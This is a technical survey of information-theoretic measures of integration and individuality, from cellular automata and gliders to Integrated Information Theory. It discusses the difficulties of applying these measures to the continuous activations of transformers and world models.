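# Measuring integration and individuality in the continuous activations of neural networks

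## Cells, activations and mutual information

Researchers measure integration and individuality in systems with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction. A system is integrated to the extent that its whole state carries information about its past or future that its parts, taken separately, do not. A part of a system has individuality to the extent that it carries information from its own past into its own future. Measures of integration were developed in neuroscience around Integrated Information Theory, a disputed theory that links integration to consciousness. Measures of individuality come from theoretical biology and artificial life, where researchers aim to identify organisms without presupposing a membrane or a body.

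Both kinds of measure are easiest to define on a system of discrete parts, and cellular automata are a standard test case. The measures are harder to apply to a trained neural network, because its internal state consists of many real-valued activations, and a vector of activations (a latent) has no predefined division into parts.

### Cellular automata and gliders

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. All the cells update at once, in discrete time steps, and a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of a few cells around it. John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam worked out the idea in the 1940s to study self-reproduction. Astore, Frery and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane*, define it by four ingredients: the lattice of cells, the finite set of states,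 the neighbourhood of each cell, and a local rule φ. If c(x, t) is the state of cell x at time t, and N(x) is that cell together with its neighbours, then every cell obeys

c(x, t+1) = φ(c(N(x), t)).

In John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, each cell is either live or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells around it. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

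From a random start, a Life grid soon settles into a sparse scatter of small patterns, some of which move. The simplest moving pattern is the glider, which Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) defines as a nonempty 3×3 pattern that recurs every four updates, shifted by one cell both horizontally and vertically. Of the 512 possible 3×3 patterns, 16 qualify, all of them rotations or reflections of two basic shapes. The live cells go through the right changes only if every other cell in their neighbourhoods is dead, so Beer counts those dead cells as part of the glider, and as its boundary. The 24 cells just outside that boundary are the glider's immediate environment. Beer tested both shapes against all of the about 16.8 million possible settings of these 24 cells, and found that 99.57% of the settings destroyed one shape and 99.87% destroyed the other.

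Anyone watching the grid would call a glider one thing, but this is hard to capture in a formal criterion because after twelve updates the glider's 3×3 block has no cell in common with the block where it began. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani argue in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* that no method that follows a fixed set of cells can therefore identify the glider. They argue that letting the set change with time is not enough either, because the glider appears elsewhere under another initial condition, so no single assignment of cells to gliders holds for every run. Their candidates for "one thing" are therefore patterns of values, each made up of particular cells at particular times in particular states.

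When two gliders collide and one comes out, it is also unclear whether the two have produced a third or one has absorbed the other and grown. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, observe that methods which identify gliders one time step at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Their own measure could in principle distinguish them, but they had not shown that it does so for gliders.

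Other researchers consider only sets of variables. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that individuals are aggregates that "propagate" information from their past into their future, and that individuality is a matter of degree.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

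H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning a second variable Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. For discrete variables, mutual information is never negative and never exceeds the entropy of either variable. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average, when a third variable Z is already known.

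Time-delayed mutual information is the mutual information between a system's states at two moments. If X(t) is the state at time t, then I(X(t); X(t+1)) measures how much knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) uses it to track how much information a system preserves as it evolves.

Two cells are enough to illustrate all of these. Cells A and B each have the value 0 or 1. At every step, B keeps its value, and A becomes 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal.

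| A and B now | A and B next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose all four joint states are equally likely. Each cell then has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so the mutual information between A and B at any one moment is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The present pair determines the next pair, and each row of the table leads to a different outcome, so the time-delayed mutual information of the whole is 2 bits. For B alone it is 1 bit. For A alone it is 0, because A's next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever its present value. But if B is known, A's present value determines its next value, so the conditional mutual information I(A(t); A(t+1) | B(t)) is 1 bit.

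The pair therefore carries 2 bits into the next step, while its cells separately carry 0 and 1. The remaining bit is synergy, information that several variables provide only together. Measures of integration are meant to capture this kind of surplus.

Noise makes these values fractional. If noise flips the value of B on one step in ten, the time-delayed mutual information of B falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. The values depend on the distribution of states as much as on the rule. If the noiseless pair starts at 0, 0 on every run, it stays there. Its state is then never uncertain, so every quantity above is zero, even though the rule is the same.

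### Continuous variables

For a variable that can take any real value, the usual substitute for entropy is differential entropy, with an integral over a probability density in place of the sum:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Differential entropy depends on the unit of measurement. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 metre, its density is 1 throughout that range, so its differential entropy is 0 bits. In millimetres the same length runs from 0 to 1,000, and the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In kilometres it is about −10 bits, even though our knowledge of the length hasn't changed.

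The problem comes from how the discrete formula is extended to continuous variables. If the line is divided into small bins of width δ, the ordinary entropy of the bin number is close to h(X) − log₂ δ. The second term grows without limit as the bins shrink, and the definition of differential entropy drops it. The remaining term, h(X), measures uncertainty relative to a bin one unit wide, so its value changes with the unit.

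Mutual information avoids this problem because the divergent terms cancel, as Mediano and colleagues explain. In H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), the two single entropies contribute −log₂ δ each, and the joint entropy, which uses square bins of area δ², contains −2 log₂ δ, which is subtracted. Rescaling has no effect either, since multiplying X by 1,000 adds about 10 bits to both h(X) and h(X,Y). More generally, any one-to-one relabelling of X or of Y leaves I(X;Y) unchanged.

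Two jointly Gaussian variables (each follows a bell curve, as does every weighted sum of them) make a convenient check. If their correlation is ρ, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits, whatever units the variables are measured in.

By the same formula, mutual information grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1. It is 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99 and 4.5 bits at 0.999. A two-state cell can share at most 1 bit, but two real numbers have no such limit because, if they are exact, they can share infinitely many digits.

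### Two kinds of latent

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a vector to each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions. With x(i, l) for the stream at token position i after layer l,

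x_mid(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + attention output,

x(i, l) = x_mid(i, l) + feedforward output.

The attention block has several heads, each of which gathers information from the current position and earlier ones. The feedforward block works on one position at a time. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions.

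Because layers add to the stream without overwriting it, whatever one layer writes stays there until another removes it. Some of the mutual information between successive layers therefore comes from the architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. Some recent models have more than one stream. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) stabilised a design with learned mixing between several parallel streams, and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses four streams.

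The second kind of latent belongs to world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. A common design, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, splits the internal state in two. A deterministic part h carries memory, and a random part z represents uncertainty:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)), with z(t) drawn from a distribution that depends on h(t).

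Here a is the agent's action. When the network receives observations, it infers z from h and the current observation. It can also run without observations by drawing each z from its own prediction, which researchers call dreaming. A dreaming world model is fairly close to a cellular automaton running by itself, except that its states also depend on the actions.

Such a state can be partly discrete. In *ARROW* (2026), which follows the widely used DreamerV3 design, h is a vector of real numbers but z consists of 32 discrete variables with 32 possible values each. So z has a finite alphabet and can hold up to 160 bits, but its roughly 10⁴⁸ combinations are far too many to tabulate.

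### What cells supply and latents lack

In their first paper on patterns, Biehl and colleagues restrict their formal definition to finite, discrete-time systems with a given "space-like" and "time-like" structure. They regard finiteness as a convenience but consider the structure in space and time necessary. A cellular automaton has all of these properties from the start. The table compares it with the two kinds of latent, with *ARROW* as the model for the last column.

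| Cellular automaton | Residual stream | World-model state |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of parts, the cells | Coordinates with no guaranteed meaning | The same for h; separate variables in z |
| Finitely many states per part | Real numbers | Real numbers in h; 32 values per variable in z |
| A neighbourhood for each part | None: a layer can combine all coordinates at once | None: an update can combine all coordinates at once |
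| One clock | Two candidates, layers and token positions | One clock |
| States that recur and can be counted | Vectors that practically never recur | Joint states that practically never recur |

A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so the residual stream, like a cellular automaton, technically has finitely many states. But with 1,000 coordinates of 16 bits each, it has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many for the finiteness to be of practical use. Large automata also have too many global states, but their rule is the same everywhere, so every 3×3 patch of a Life grid is another sample from the same 512 possibilities.

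Neither layers nor tokens in a transformer behave quite like the time steps of an automaton. If each layer is a step, the rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights, and the process ends at the last layer. If each token is a step, the rule stays the same, but the stream at layer l for one token is not an input to the stream at layer l for the next. Both draw on layer l−1, so when the model processes a given text, mutual information between them reflects shared inputs from lower layers, not information passing from one to the other.

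Each missing item causes its own difficulty. Without a fixed list of parts, any comparison of a whole with its parts depends on the units a researcher picks, and rotating the axes can change the answer without changing the network's behaviour. Without neighbourhoods, any subset of units is a candidate part, so 1,000 units can be cut in two in 2⁹⁹⁹ − 1 ways, too many to search for the weakest cut. Without finitely many states, the mutual information between successive states of a deterministic network can be infinite, and the researcher has to decide where randomness enters. An early and influential measure of integration is also unusable here. It weights all possible past states equally, and Mediano and colleagues note that this confines it in practice to discrete systems whose next state depends only on the present one. Without a single clock, "the next state" can mean the state at the next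 layer or at the next token, and a result for layers need not hold for tokens. Without states that recur, nobody can estimate probabilities by counting. Even for discrete data, Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) warn in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* that putting observed frequencies straight into the formulas almost inevitably causes serious bias. Estimators that work without bins help to some degree, but a researcher will usually still need surrogate or control data to tell whether a value above zero is an effect or only bias.

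## Measures of individuality defined on cells

Krakauer and colleagues apply their measures to a set of variables and treat all the others as its environment, while Biehl and colleagues assess patterns of values. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026), the most recent proposal, follows regions of a run through which changes travel. All three start from separate parts with finitely many states, so none applies directly to a latent.

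### Three forms of individuality

Write S and E for the present states of a system and its environment, and S′ for the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues assume that both have finitely many states and that S and E together fix the probabilities of S′. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total, I(S′; S,E), in two ways:

I(S′; S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S′; S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E).

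The top line assigns to the system everything its own past predicts, and to the environment only what it adds. The bottom line does the reverse. They can differ because S and E may carry some of the same information, and the mathematics does not determine which of the two that shared information should be assigned to.

Three of the four terms each define a form of individuality. Organismal individuality is I(S′;S), the time-delayed mutual information of the system, which includes whatever the system has already stored about its surroundings. Colonial individuality is I(S′;S|E), the information the system's past adds once the environment is known. The paper associates it with microbes, which store little about their environment and regulate themselves by constant interaction with it. Driven individuality is I(S′;E|S), new information that flows in from outside, as when a temperature gradient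 sustains a vortex in a fluid. If this term is zero, the system is informationally closed. The environment can still affect a closed system, but the system's own state already predicts those effects.

The three measures can differ even when the system and the environment are one binary cell each. In the table, "random" means that E is a fresh coin flip at every step. The total I(S′; S,E) is 1 bit in every row.

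| Rule for S′ | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps its value; E is random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S copies E; E is random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S copies E; E keeps its value nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| S becomes 1 if S and E differ, otherwise 0; E is random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These rules are limiting cases of a family that Krakauer and colleagues study. Their cells take the values −1 and +1, and the log-odds that S′ is +1 are 2(δ + αS + βE + γSE), where δ is a constant bias and α, β and γ are the strengths of memory, of the environment's influence and of the interaction between the two. With a random environment and γ at zero, organismal and colonial individuality are hard to tell apart. As γ grows, organismal individuality remains only where memory is strong, and colonial individuality becomes almost the same as driven individuality, as in the last row.

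In the third row, the system has no memory of its own and at each step copies the environment's previous value. It still has 0.53 bits of organismal individuality, because the environment changes slowly. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which information that used to flow in from outside is now inside the system. A sceptic could equally say that the system only reflects its environment. The colonial score of 0 does show that the system lacks its own memory, so the two scores are more informative together than either is alone.

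To make the ambiguity explicit, the paper uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information S and E provide about S′ into four pieces: what both provide (shared), what only S provides, what only E provides, and what they provide only in combination (synergy). Organismal individuality is the shared piece plus the piece unique to S, and colonial individuality is the synergy plus the piece unique to S. Researchers still dispute how to calculate the pieces, but the choice does not affect organismal minus colonial individuality, which equals shared information minus synergy under any of the proposals. This difference is +0.53 bits in the third row and −1 bit in the fourth.

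### Individuality without an observed distribution

The system follows the same rule in the second and third rows, and only the environment's behaviour differs. In *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025) object to measures that depend in this way on the distribution of observed states. They argue that this distribution varies with the starting conditions and with how long the system has run, whereas the capacity to respond flexibly to an environment belongs to the mechanism, which stays the same.

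They therefore use effective information (EI), the mutual information between a mechanism's input and its output when a researcher sets the input at random, with every state equally likely. Their measure, flexibility, is

EI(S,E → S′) − EI(S → S′) − EI(E → S′).

Setting S and E independently removes any correlation between them. Under the axioms the paper adopts, they then share no information about S′, and what remains after the subtraction is synergy. The rule that copies E and the rule that keeps S both have a flexibility of 0 whatever the environment does, and only the last rule in the table scores 1 bit. Flexibility is narrower than individuality in the earlier sense because a perfect memory scores 0.

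Yang and colleagues compared flexibility with ordinary mutual information on the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells whose next states depend only on their own state and those of their two neighbours. They ran rows of ten cells for 200 steps from every possible starting state. For some rules, the mutual information between a cell's successive states depended heavily on the starting state, while flexibility did not, because it is calculated from the rule table alone. Average flexibility rose from the rules that settle down to those that produce complex behaviour. In published models of gene regulation, feedback loops had the highest average flexibility of the three-gene circuits. The result was more modest in a direct test of response to changing surroundings, where flexibility had a correlation of 0.487 with the mutual information between successive states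 when the environment was switched.

### Why larger candidates score higher

Organismal individuality cannot fall when the candidate grows. Suppose that some variables ΔS move from the environment into the system. Krakauer and colleagues show that the enlarged system has

I(S′,ΔS′; S,ΔS) = I(S′;S) + I(ΔS′;S|S′) + I(S′,ΔS′;ΔS|S).

Both added terms are conditional mutual informations, which are never negative, so adding cells to a candidate never lowers its score. The same is true of colonial individuality, so no candidate can score higher than the whole system on either measure. This advantage would remain with unlimited data, unlike the statistical errors that can also favour some candidates. Driven individuality can rise or fall as cells are added, but it is zero once the candidate includes every cell.

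A set of cells can score high without being unified. Suppose ten cells never interact and each keeps its value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any k of them carry k bits into the next step, so all ten together score 10 bits.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't locate a boundary and say that a penalty on size would be necessary, but they don't specify one. The obvious choice, a fixed penalty of c bits per cell, fails on the ten cells. A candidate of k cells scores k(1 − c), so the full set wins whenever c is below 1, and every candidate has a negative score when c is above 1. No value of c yields ten individuals with positive scores. A penalty that grows faster than the number of cells could do so, but someone would have to choose its formula, and that choice would largely determine how big individuals are.

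Flexibility doesn't have this problem, since a candidate that includes everything has no environment and so scores 0. The more promising remedy for a measure of individuality is to compare a candidate with its own parts. Measures of integrated information do this for sets of variables, and Biehl and colleagues do it for patterns.

### Patterns whose parts make each other more probable

Let x be a pattern of the kind that Biehl and colleagues consider, π a way of dividing its cells and times into parts, and x_b the values that the pattern has in part b. The specific local integration of x under π is

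mi_π(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / ∏ p(x_b) ],

where the product runs over the parts. It is positive if the pattern is more probable than it would be if its parts were independent. Complete local integration, written ι(x), is the smallest value that mi_π(x) takes over all divisions into two or more parts. A pattern counts as an entity if ι(x) is above zero.

The idea is that every part of a real thing should make the other parts more probable. For example, half of a soap bubble exists on its own for only a split second, while a whole bubble can last for minutes, so wherever there is half a bubble, the other half is probably there too. Likewise, an arm makes the rest of a body much more probable but hardly changes the probability of a nearby rock.

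Specific local integration is never negative when averaged over all patterns on the same cells, and for two parts this average is ordinary mutual information. A single pattern can still have a negative value. This happens if its parts are common but tend to occur with exactly one of them missing.

The paper calculates entities for systems small enough to enumerate. A set of independent variables contains no entity larger than a single variable. The next system has two independent binary cells that never change, followed over three time steps. It has six variables, four possible runs and 203 ways of dividing each run. Every run contains eight entities larger than a single variable, each with an ι of exactly 1 bit and each consisting of two or three time steps of the same cell.

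A cell stays at 0 for three steps with probability 1/2, and any part of that history also has probability 1/2. Cutting the history in two gives log₂[(1/2)/(1/4)] = 1 bit, and cutting it into three gives 2 bits, so the minimum is 1 bit. The whole run has probability 1/4. Cutting it into its six single values gives 4 bits, twice as much as cutting one cell's history into single values, so the larger candidate would win again if that division were fixed. Taking the minimum over all cuts removes this preference for size. Cutting between the two cells gives log₂[(1/4)/(1/4)] = 0, which is the minimum for the whole run, so the whole run is not an entity.

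Biehl and colleagues then added noise, so that at each step the joint state of the two cells jumps to each of the three other joint states with probability 0.01. In a run without jumps, the original eight entities remained and were more than ten times as integrated as any other. Less integrated entities also appeared, and some of these spanned both cells or passed from one cell to the other. The noise links the cells because it acts on the pair as a unit, so a small score for such patterns is reasonable. The ability to change cells also matters for the original purpose of the measure, because a glider moves by changing cells.

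Entities can overlap, and parts of entities can be entities, as two steps of a three-step history are, so the measure returns a nested collection rather than a simple list. A theorem in the paper gives this collection some order. If we discard every division of a run that has a finer division with equal or lower specific local integration, the parts of the remaining divisions are all entities or single cells, and they include every entity in the run. Looking for the most independent pieces of a run thus leads to the same patterns as looking for the most integrated ones. The paper acknowledges that it identifies no formal problem to which these entities are the solution, and that without one the whole concept might be an artefact.

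The calculation is infeasible for gliders because the number of divisions grows faster than exponentially and the method needs the probability of every run. The authors estimate that the table of probabilities alone would take about 10³⁰ petabytes for a 7×7 Life grid over three steps.

### Exact copies and interventions

The formula above has a further problem when two cells always start equal and then keep their values. Each cell's value predicts the other's future as well as its own, so a pattern that covers both cells has an ι of 1 bit and counts as one entity, although neither cell can affect the other.

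Doubrovinski begins with the general form of this problem. If two regions contain exact copies of the same object, the content of each determines the content of the other, so no measure of content alone can distinguish two individuals from one. Causal effects can distinguish them, because the copies are two individuals if changing one alters its own future but not the other's.

The framework measures information in single runs, without a probability distribution over runs. The algorithmic information in x given y, written K(x|y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If x and y are exact copies, K(x|y) is a few bits, however complicated they are.

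Transmission and separation are defined by overwriting a region of cells at one time with every possible alternative, leaving all other cells as they were. The region *transmits* to a later region, at threshold k, if a program of at most k bits can locate the later region and, for at least three quarters of the alternatives, the later contents determine what was written, given at most k further bits. The region is *separated* from a later one if, for at least three quarters of the alternatives, the later contents carry at most k bits about what was written.

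A lineage is a sequence of regions, one per time step, in which each region transmits to all later ones and the contents change by at most k bits per step. Two lineages belong to the same individual if changes can pass between them. The contents may change completely over many steps, so an object can replace all of its material and remain the same individual.

Doubrovinski proves that neither information nor intervention is enough alone, using pairs of automata that produce identical runs. In the first pair, every cell holds two bits. One automaton leaves everything in place, and the other shifts the second bit of every cell one place to the right. If all the second bits start at 0, the two runs are identical and contain the same two copies of an object. Yet a change to the left copy eventually reaches the right one only under the shifting rule. In the second pair, a pattern moves to the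 right. One rule carries each cell's contents along intact, and the other reduces them to a single bit, their parity. The same changes affect the same places under both rules, so one also has to measure how much of each change arrives.

What stops the whole grid from being the one individual? It certainly transmits its own changes. Doubrovinski therefore requires a descendant region to be close to the smallest connected region that transmits. Connected means that no split of the region leaves two parts without a direct influence between them. Each requirement excludes a particular false answer:

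- Without the limit on size, any large and simply described region would qualify as long as it contained a true descendant.
- If locating the region cost nothing, a set of cells picked one by one from wherever the information had spread would qualify.
- Without connectedness, half of one copy joined to half of another would qualify, since the two halves together determine the original.

The main worked case is the parity rule on a square grid, under which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. The grid starts with any pattern in a q×q square and zeros elsewhere. After two steps, a contribution that moved north then east reaches the same cell as one that moved east then north, and the two cancel. Only contributions that moved twice in the same direction survive, so each cell is the parity of the four cells two places away. The same argument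 can be repeated for each doubling of the number of steps. When the number of steps is a power of two and at least q, the grid therefore holds exactly four copies of the original pattern, moved north, south, east and west.

The fission theorem also covers the times in between. Four q×q windows move outward by one cell per step, and at every step the contents of each window completely determine the original pattern, even when they look nothing like it. From step q onwards, a change made in one window never reaches another, because changes spread at one cell per step and the windows move apart too fast. So there is one individual at the start and four from step q at the latest. The split holds for every threshold from a fixed constant up to about q² bits, the full capacity of the square. Doubrovinski uses the length of this range to measure how robust the split is. The constants have no stated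 values, so the result is informative only for squares large enough to outweigh them.

This count applies to four lineages specified in the theorem. A second theorem shows that at sufficiently large powers of two every descendant region must lie almost entirely in one of the four windows, but a count over all possible lineages remains a conjecture. The original square is not special, since the parity rule copies every pattern in the same way. The paper also proves that no region stands out from others of its shape by being better insulated from its surroundings. Finding a rule where some regions stand out, perhaps because they repair their own boundaries, is an open problem. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, formulated the definitions and proved the theorems under Doubrovinski's direction.

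### What a latent would have to supply

The measures differ in what they take as given, and so in what would have to replace it in a latent.

| Measure | Takes as given | Substitute in a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Three forms of individuality (Krakauer and colleagues) | Variables to divide into system and environment; finite states; a distribution | Chosen units; estimated densities; a chosen set of inputs |
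| Local integration (Biehl and colleagues) | A finite list of variables; the probability of every run | Chosen units; a model of their joint density; a shortlist of divisions |
| Flexibility (Yang and colleagues) | Finite states; a known transition table; uniform interventions | A chosen distribution of artificial activations |
| Lineages (Doubrovinski) | Cells; a graph of direct influences; permitted interventions | Units that can be overwritten separately; a cutoff for influence; limited precision |

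Krakauer and colleagues do not expect anyone to know the right division or time scale in advance, but they require measurements in an appropriate coordinate frame. For an automaton, the frame is the grid, and the search covers a finite number of sets of cells. A latent has infinitely many subspaces, any of which could be the system. The distribution is also a choice, because it depends on the inputs the network receives.

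Local integration can be extended to continuous activations because every unit appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the formula. A ratio of probability densities can therefore replace the ratio of probabilities, and the scale cancels as it does in mutual information. But computing the score requires the joint density at a single point, so estimation errors are not averaged out. If one unit is an exact function of the others, the joint density does not exist and the score is infinite.

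Flexibility does not extend directly to continuous activations because it relies on a uniform distribution, and none exists over all real numbers. One could set activations uniformly within a bounded range, but the result would depend on the range, and the network would never produce most of the vectors inside it. Yang and colleagues leave the continuous version to future work. They recovered flexibility from data by training a small neural network to imitate an unknown mechanism, but that mechanism had only 32 joint input states, and the training data sampled all of them evenly.

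Interventions are easier in a trained network than in most natural systems, because a researcher can overwrite any activation and rerun the rest of the computation. Doubrovinski's other conditions are harder to apply. In a layer where every unit influences every other, all regions are connected, so requiring connectedness excludes nothing unless the researcher ignores weak influences. The size limit counts cells, and counting coordinates instead means little until someone fixes their precision. Doubrovinski suggests measuring size by information, but has not checked whether the second theorem on the parity rule still holds under that measure.

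The definitions also depend on which parts a researcher may overwrite separately. Relabelling the cells does not change the results, apart from a constant shift in the threshold, but an arbitrary recoding of the whole configuration can make two copies indistinguishable from one. Rotating a latent's axes mixes its coordinates, so it is not a relabelling either.

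## Integrated information for continuous variables

Measures of integrated information score a system by how much information it loses when divided into parts, using the division that loses the least. The best known is Φ, the central quantity of Integrated Information Theory (IIT). Nobody can compute Φ on continuous activations, because its definition requires a probability distribution that does not exist for them. Researchers use substitutes instead, but these give conflicting results even on networks of two nodes.

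### Why Φ is undefined for continuous states

Φ is meant to capture how far the present state of a system narrows down its past state, beyond what the parts narrow down separately. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, set out the calculation for IIT 3.0, the version current at the time. If X₀ and X₁ are successive states, it starts from

P(X₀, X₁) = P(X₁|X₀) · P_u(X₀).

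The system's dynamics determine P(X₁|X₀), and P_u is a uniform distribution over past states. The joint distribution gives the probability of each past state given the present one, both for the whole and for each part. Φ is the distance between the distribution for the whole and the product of the distributions for the parts, at the cut that minimizes this distance. The theory then takes the largest Φ over all "grainings", or ways of dividing the system into components, time steps and component states.

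Both factors on the right can fail to exist. As with flexibility, there is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, because a constant density over an infinite line cannot add up to 1, and a bounded range gives a result that depends on the range. Suppose X₁ is X₀ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If X₀ is uniform between −100 and 100, X₁ carries about 5.6 bits of information about X₀. Doubling the range to −200 to 200 raises this to 6.6 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit. IIT treats Φ as a property of the system itself, so it should not depend on a range chosen by an observer. Computers store each activation in finitely many bits, so a uniform distribution over bit patterns does exist, but using it doesn't help much. In the usual floating-point formats, about half the patterns represent numbers between −1 and 1, so the result would partly reflect the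 number format.

The other factor, P(X₁|X₀), is fixed only if the dynamics are Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state. In Barrett and Mediano's example, a random walk moves up or down by 1 at each step, and an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. The probability that it stays above the threshold depends on how far above it is, which the observer doesn't record. To calculate this probability, one would have to assume a distribution over all positions above the threshold, and again no uniform one exists.

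Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, points out that a process with finite memory becomes memoryless once its state is defined to include enough of the past. This makes the second problem milder for neural networks than for brains. A world model's state is memoryless by design, given the agent's action, and a transformer's residual streams at all token positions together determine the streams at the next layer. The stream at one position is not enough, because attention also draws on other positions. However, IIT maximises over all grainings, so a single graining with memory leaves Φ undefined, even if others are memoryless.

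Barrett and Mediano also object that Φ requires a distance between states, and that no distance is canonical once components can take more than two values. One could add up the differences between components, take the square root of the sum of their squares, or use only the largest.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find that IIT 4.0, a later version of the theory, still uses the uniform prior and still requires memoryless dynamics. They add that nobody has run the full algorithm on a realistic model of a physical system, only on toy systems of binary units. It is also unknown whether the algorithm's outputs stay bounded as a continuous variable is divided into more and more discrete states.

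### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues object to calling practical measures approximations to Φ, as papers often do. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and the gap between them can be bounded. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates a rocket's path under general relativity because physicists can calculate the size of the error. Gross domestic product is informative about a country's standard of living, but it is only a proxy because no formula connects the two.

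The same number can be an approximation of one quantity and a proxy for another. Barrett and colleagues discuss the example of transfer entropy, a measure of directed information flow. An estimate of transfer entropy from finite data approximates the value that unlimited data would give. But the transfer entropy between two scalp electrodes is only a proxy for the flow of information between the brain regions underneath.

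Φ is undefined for latents, so a good estimate of one of the measures below approximates the true value of that measure on the activations, not Φ. Barrett and colleagues say that the proxies in use reflect at most two of the six properties from which IIT derives Φ, so a high or low score on a proxy is weak evidence about what IIT would imply for a network.

### Measures built on observed dynamics

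Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, proposed two measures for data from systems that are neither discrete nor memoryless. Later work adopted their approach of replacing the uniform prior with the distribution of states that the system actually visits. Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes the system's dynamics and not its mechanism, a limitation that flexibility avoids.

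Tegmark sorted hundreds of possible measures by how they cut the system and how they compare the cut system with the original, and found that only a handful had a minimum set of desirable properties. Mediano and colleagues compared six measures, some of them outside Tegmark's scheme. In the formulas below, X is the state of the whole system, X′ is its state one step later, and M_k and M_k′ are the corresponding states of part k.

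Whole-minus-sum integrated information is the simplest:

φ = I(X;X′) − Σ I(M_k;M_k′).

For the two cells A and B of the first section, where B keeps its value and A becomes 1 if the two differ, φ is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit. This result departs from IIT, because influence runs only from B to A, and Tegmark notes that IIT requires integration to be zero in such one-way cases.

Now suppose two cells always hold the same value and never change it. The whole carries 1 bit forward and so does each cell, so the information that both cells hold is subtracted twice and φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading φ as net synergy, which makes negative values less strange. On this reading, a positive φ means that the whole predicts better than the parts do, but synergy can still be present when φ is negative.

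Stochastic interaction replaces lost information with added uncertainty:

φ̃ = Σ H(M_k|M_k′) − H(X|X′).

Under a uniform prior, φ and φ̃ are equal. Under an observed distribution they differ by the correlation between the parts at a single moment:

φ̃ = φ + [Σ H(M_k) − H(X)].

The term in brackets is never negative and is large enough to keep φ̃ from falling below zero. For the two identical cells it is 1 bit, which brings φ̃ to 0. But φ̃ mixes influence over time with correlation at one time, and it can exceed the time-delayed mutual information of the whole system. Mediano and colleagues assume that the system's statistics do not change over time. The statistics do change between two layers of a network, so φ̃ there depends on whether the bracketed term uses the correlation in the earlier layer or the later one.

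Integrated synergy, ψ, subtracts everything that the parts can provide without being combined:

ψ = I(X;X′) − I_∪(M₁, …, M_r; X′).

The last term, the union information, counts only once any information that several parts share. Calculating it requires a definition of shared information, and researchers do not agree on one. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues use the largest value of I(M_k;X′).

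Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, introduced a measure that treats the system as a communication channel. A receiver tries to recover X from X′, but uses a simplified model in which each part depends only on its own past, q(x′|x) = ∏ q(m_k′|m_k). The measure is the information that the receiver loses by using the wrong model:

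Φ* = I(X;X′) − max_β Ĩ(β), where

Ĩ(β) = −Σ p(x′) log Σ p(x) q(x′|x)^β + Σ p(x,x′) log q(x′|x)^β.

In the first term, the inner sum is over x and the outer sum is over x′. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. The exponent β adjusts how strongly the receiver relies on the model. Implementations for Gaussian data should use the formula that Mediano and colleagues derive, because they found that the formula in the preprint by Oizumi and colleagues was incorrect, although the preprint's simulations were right.

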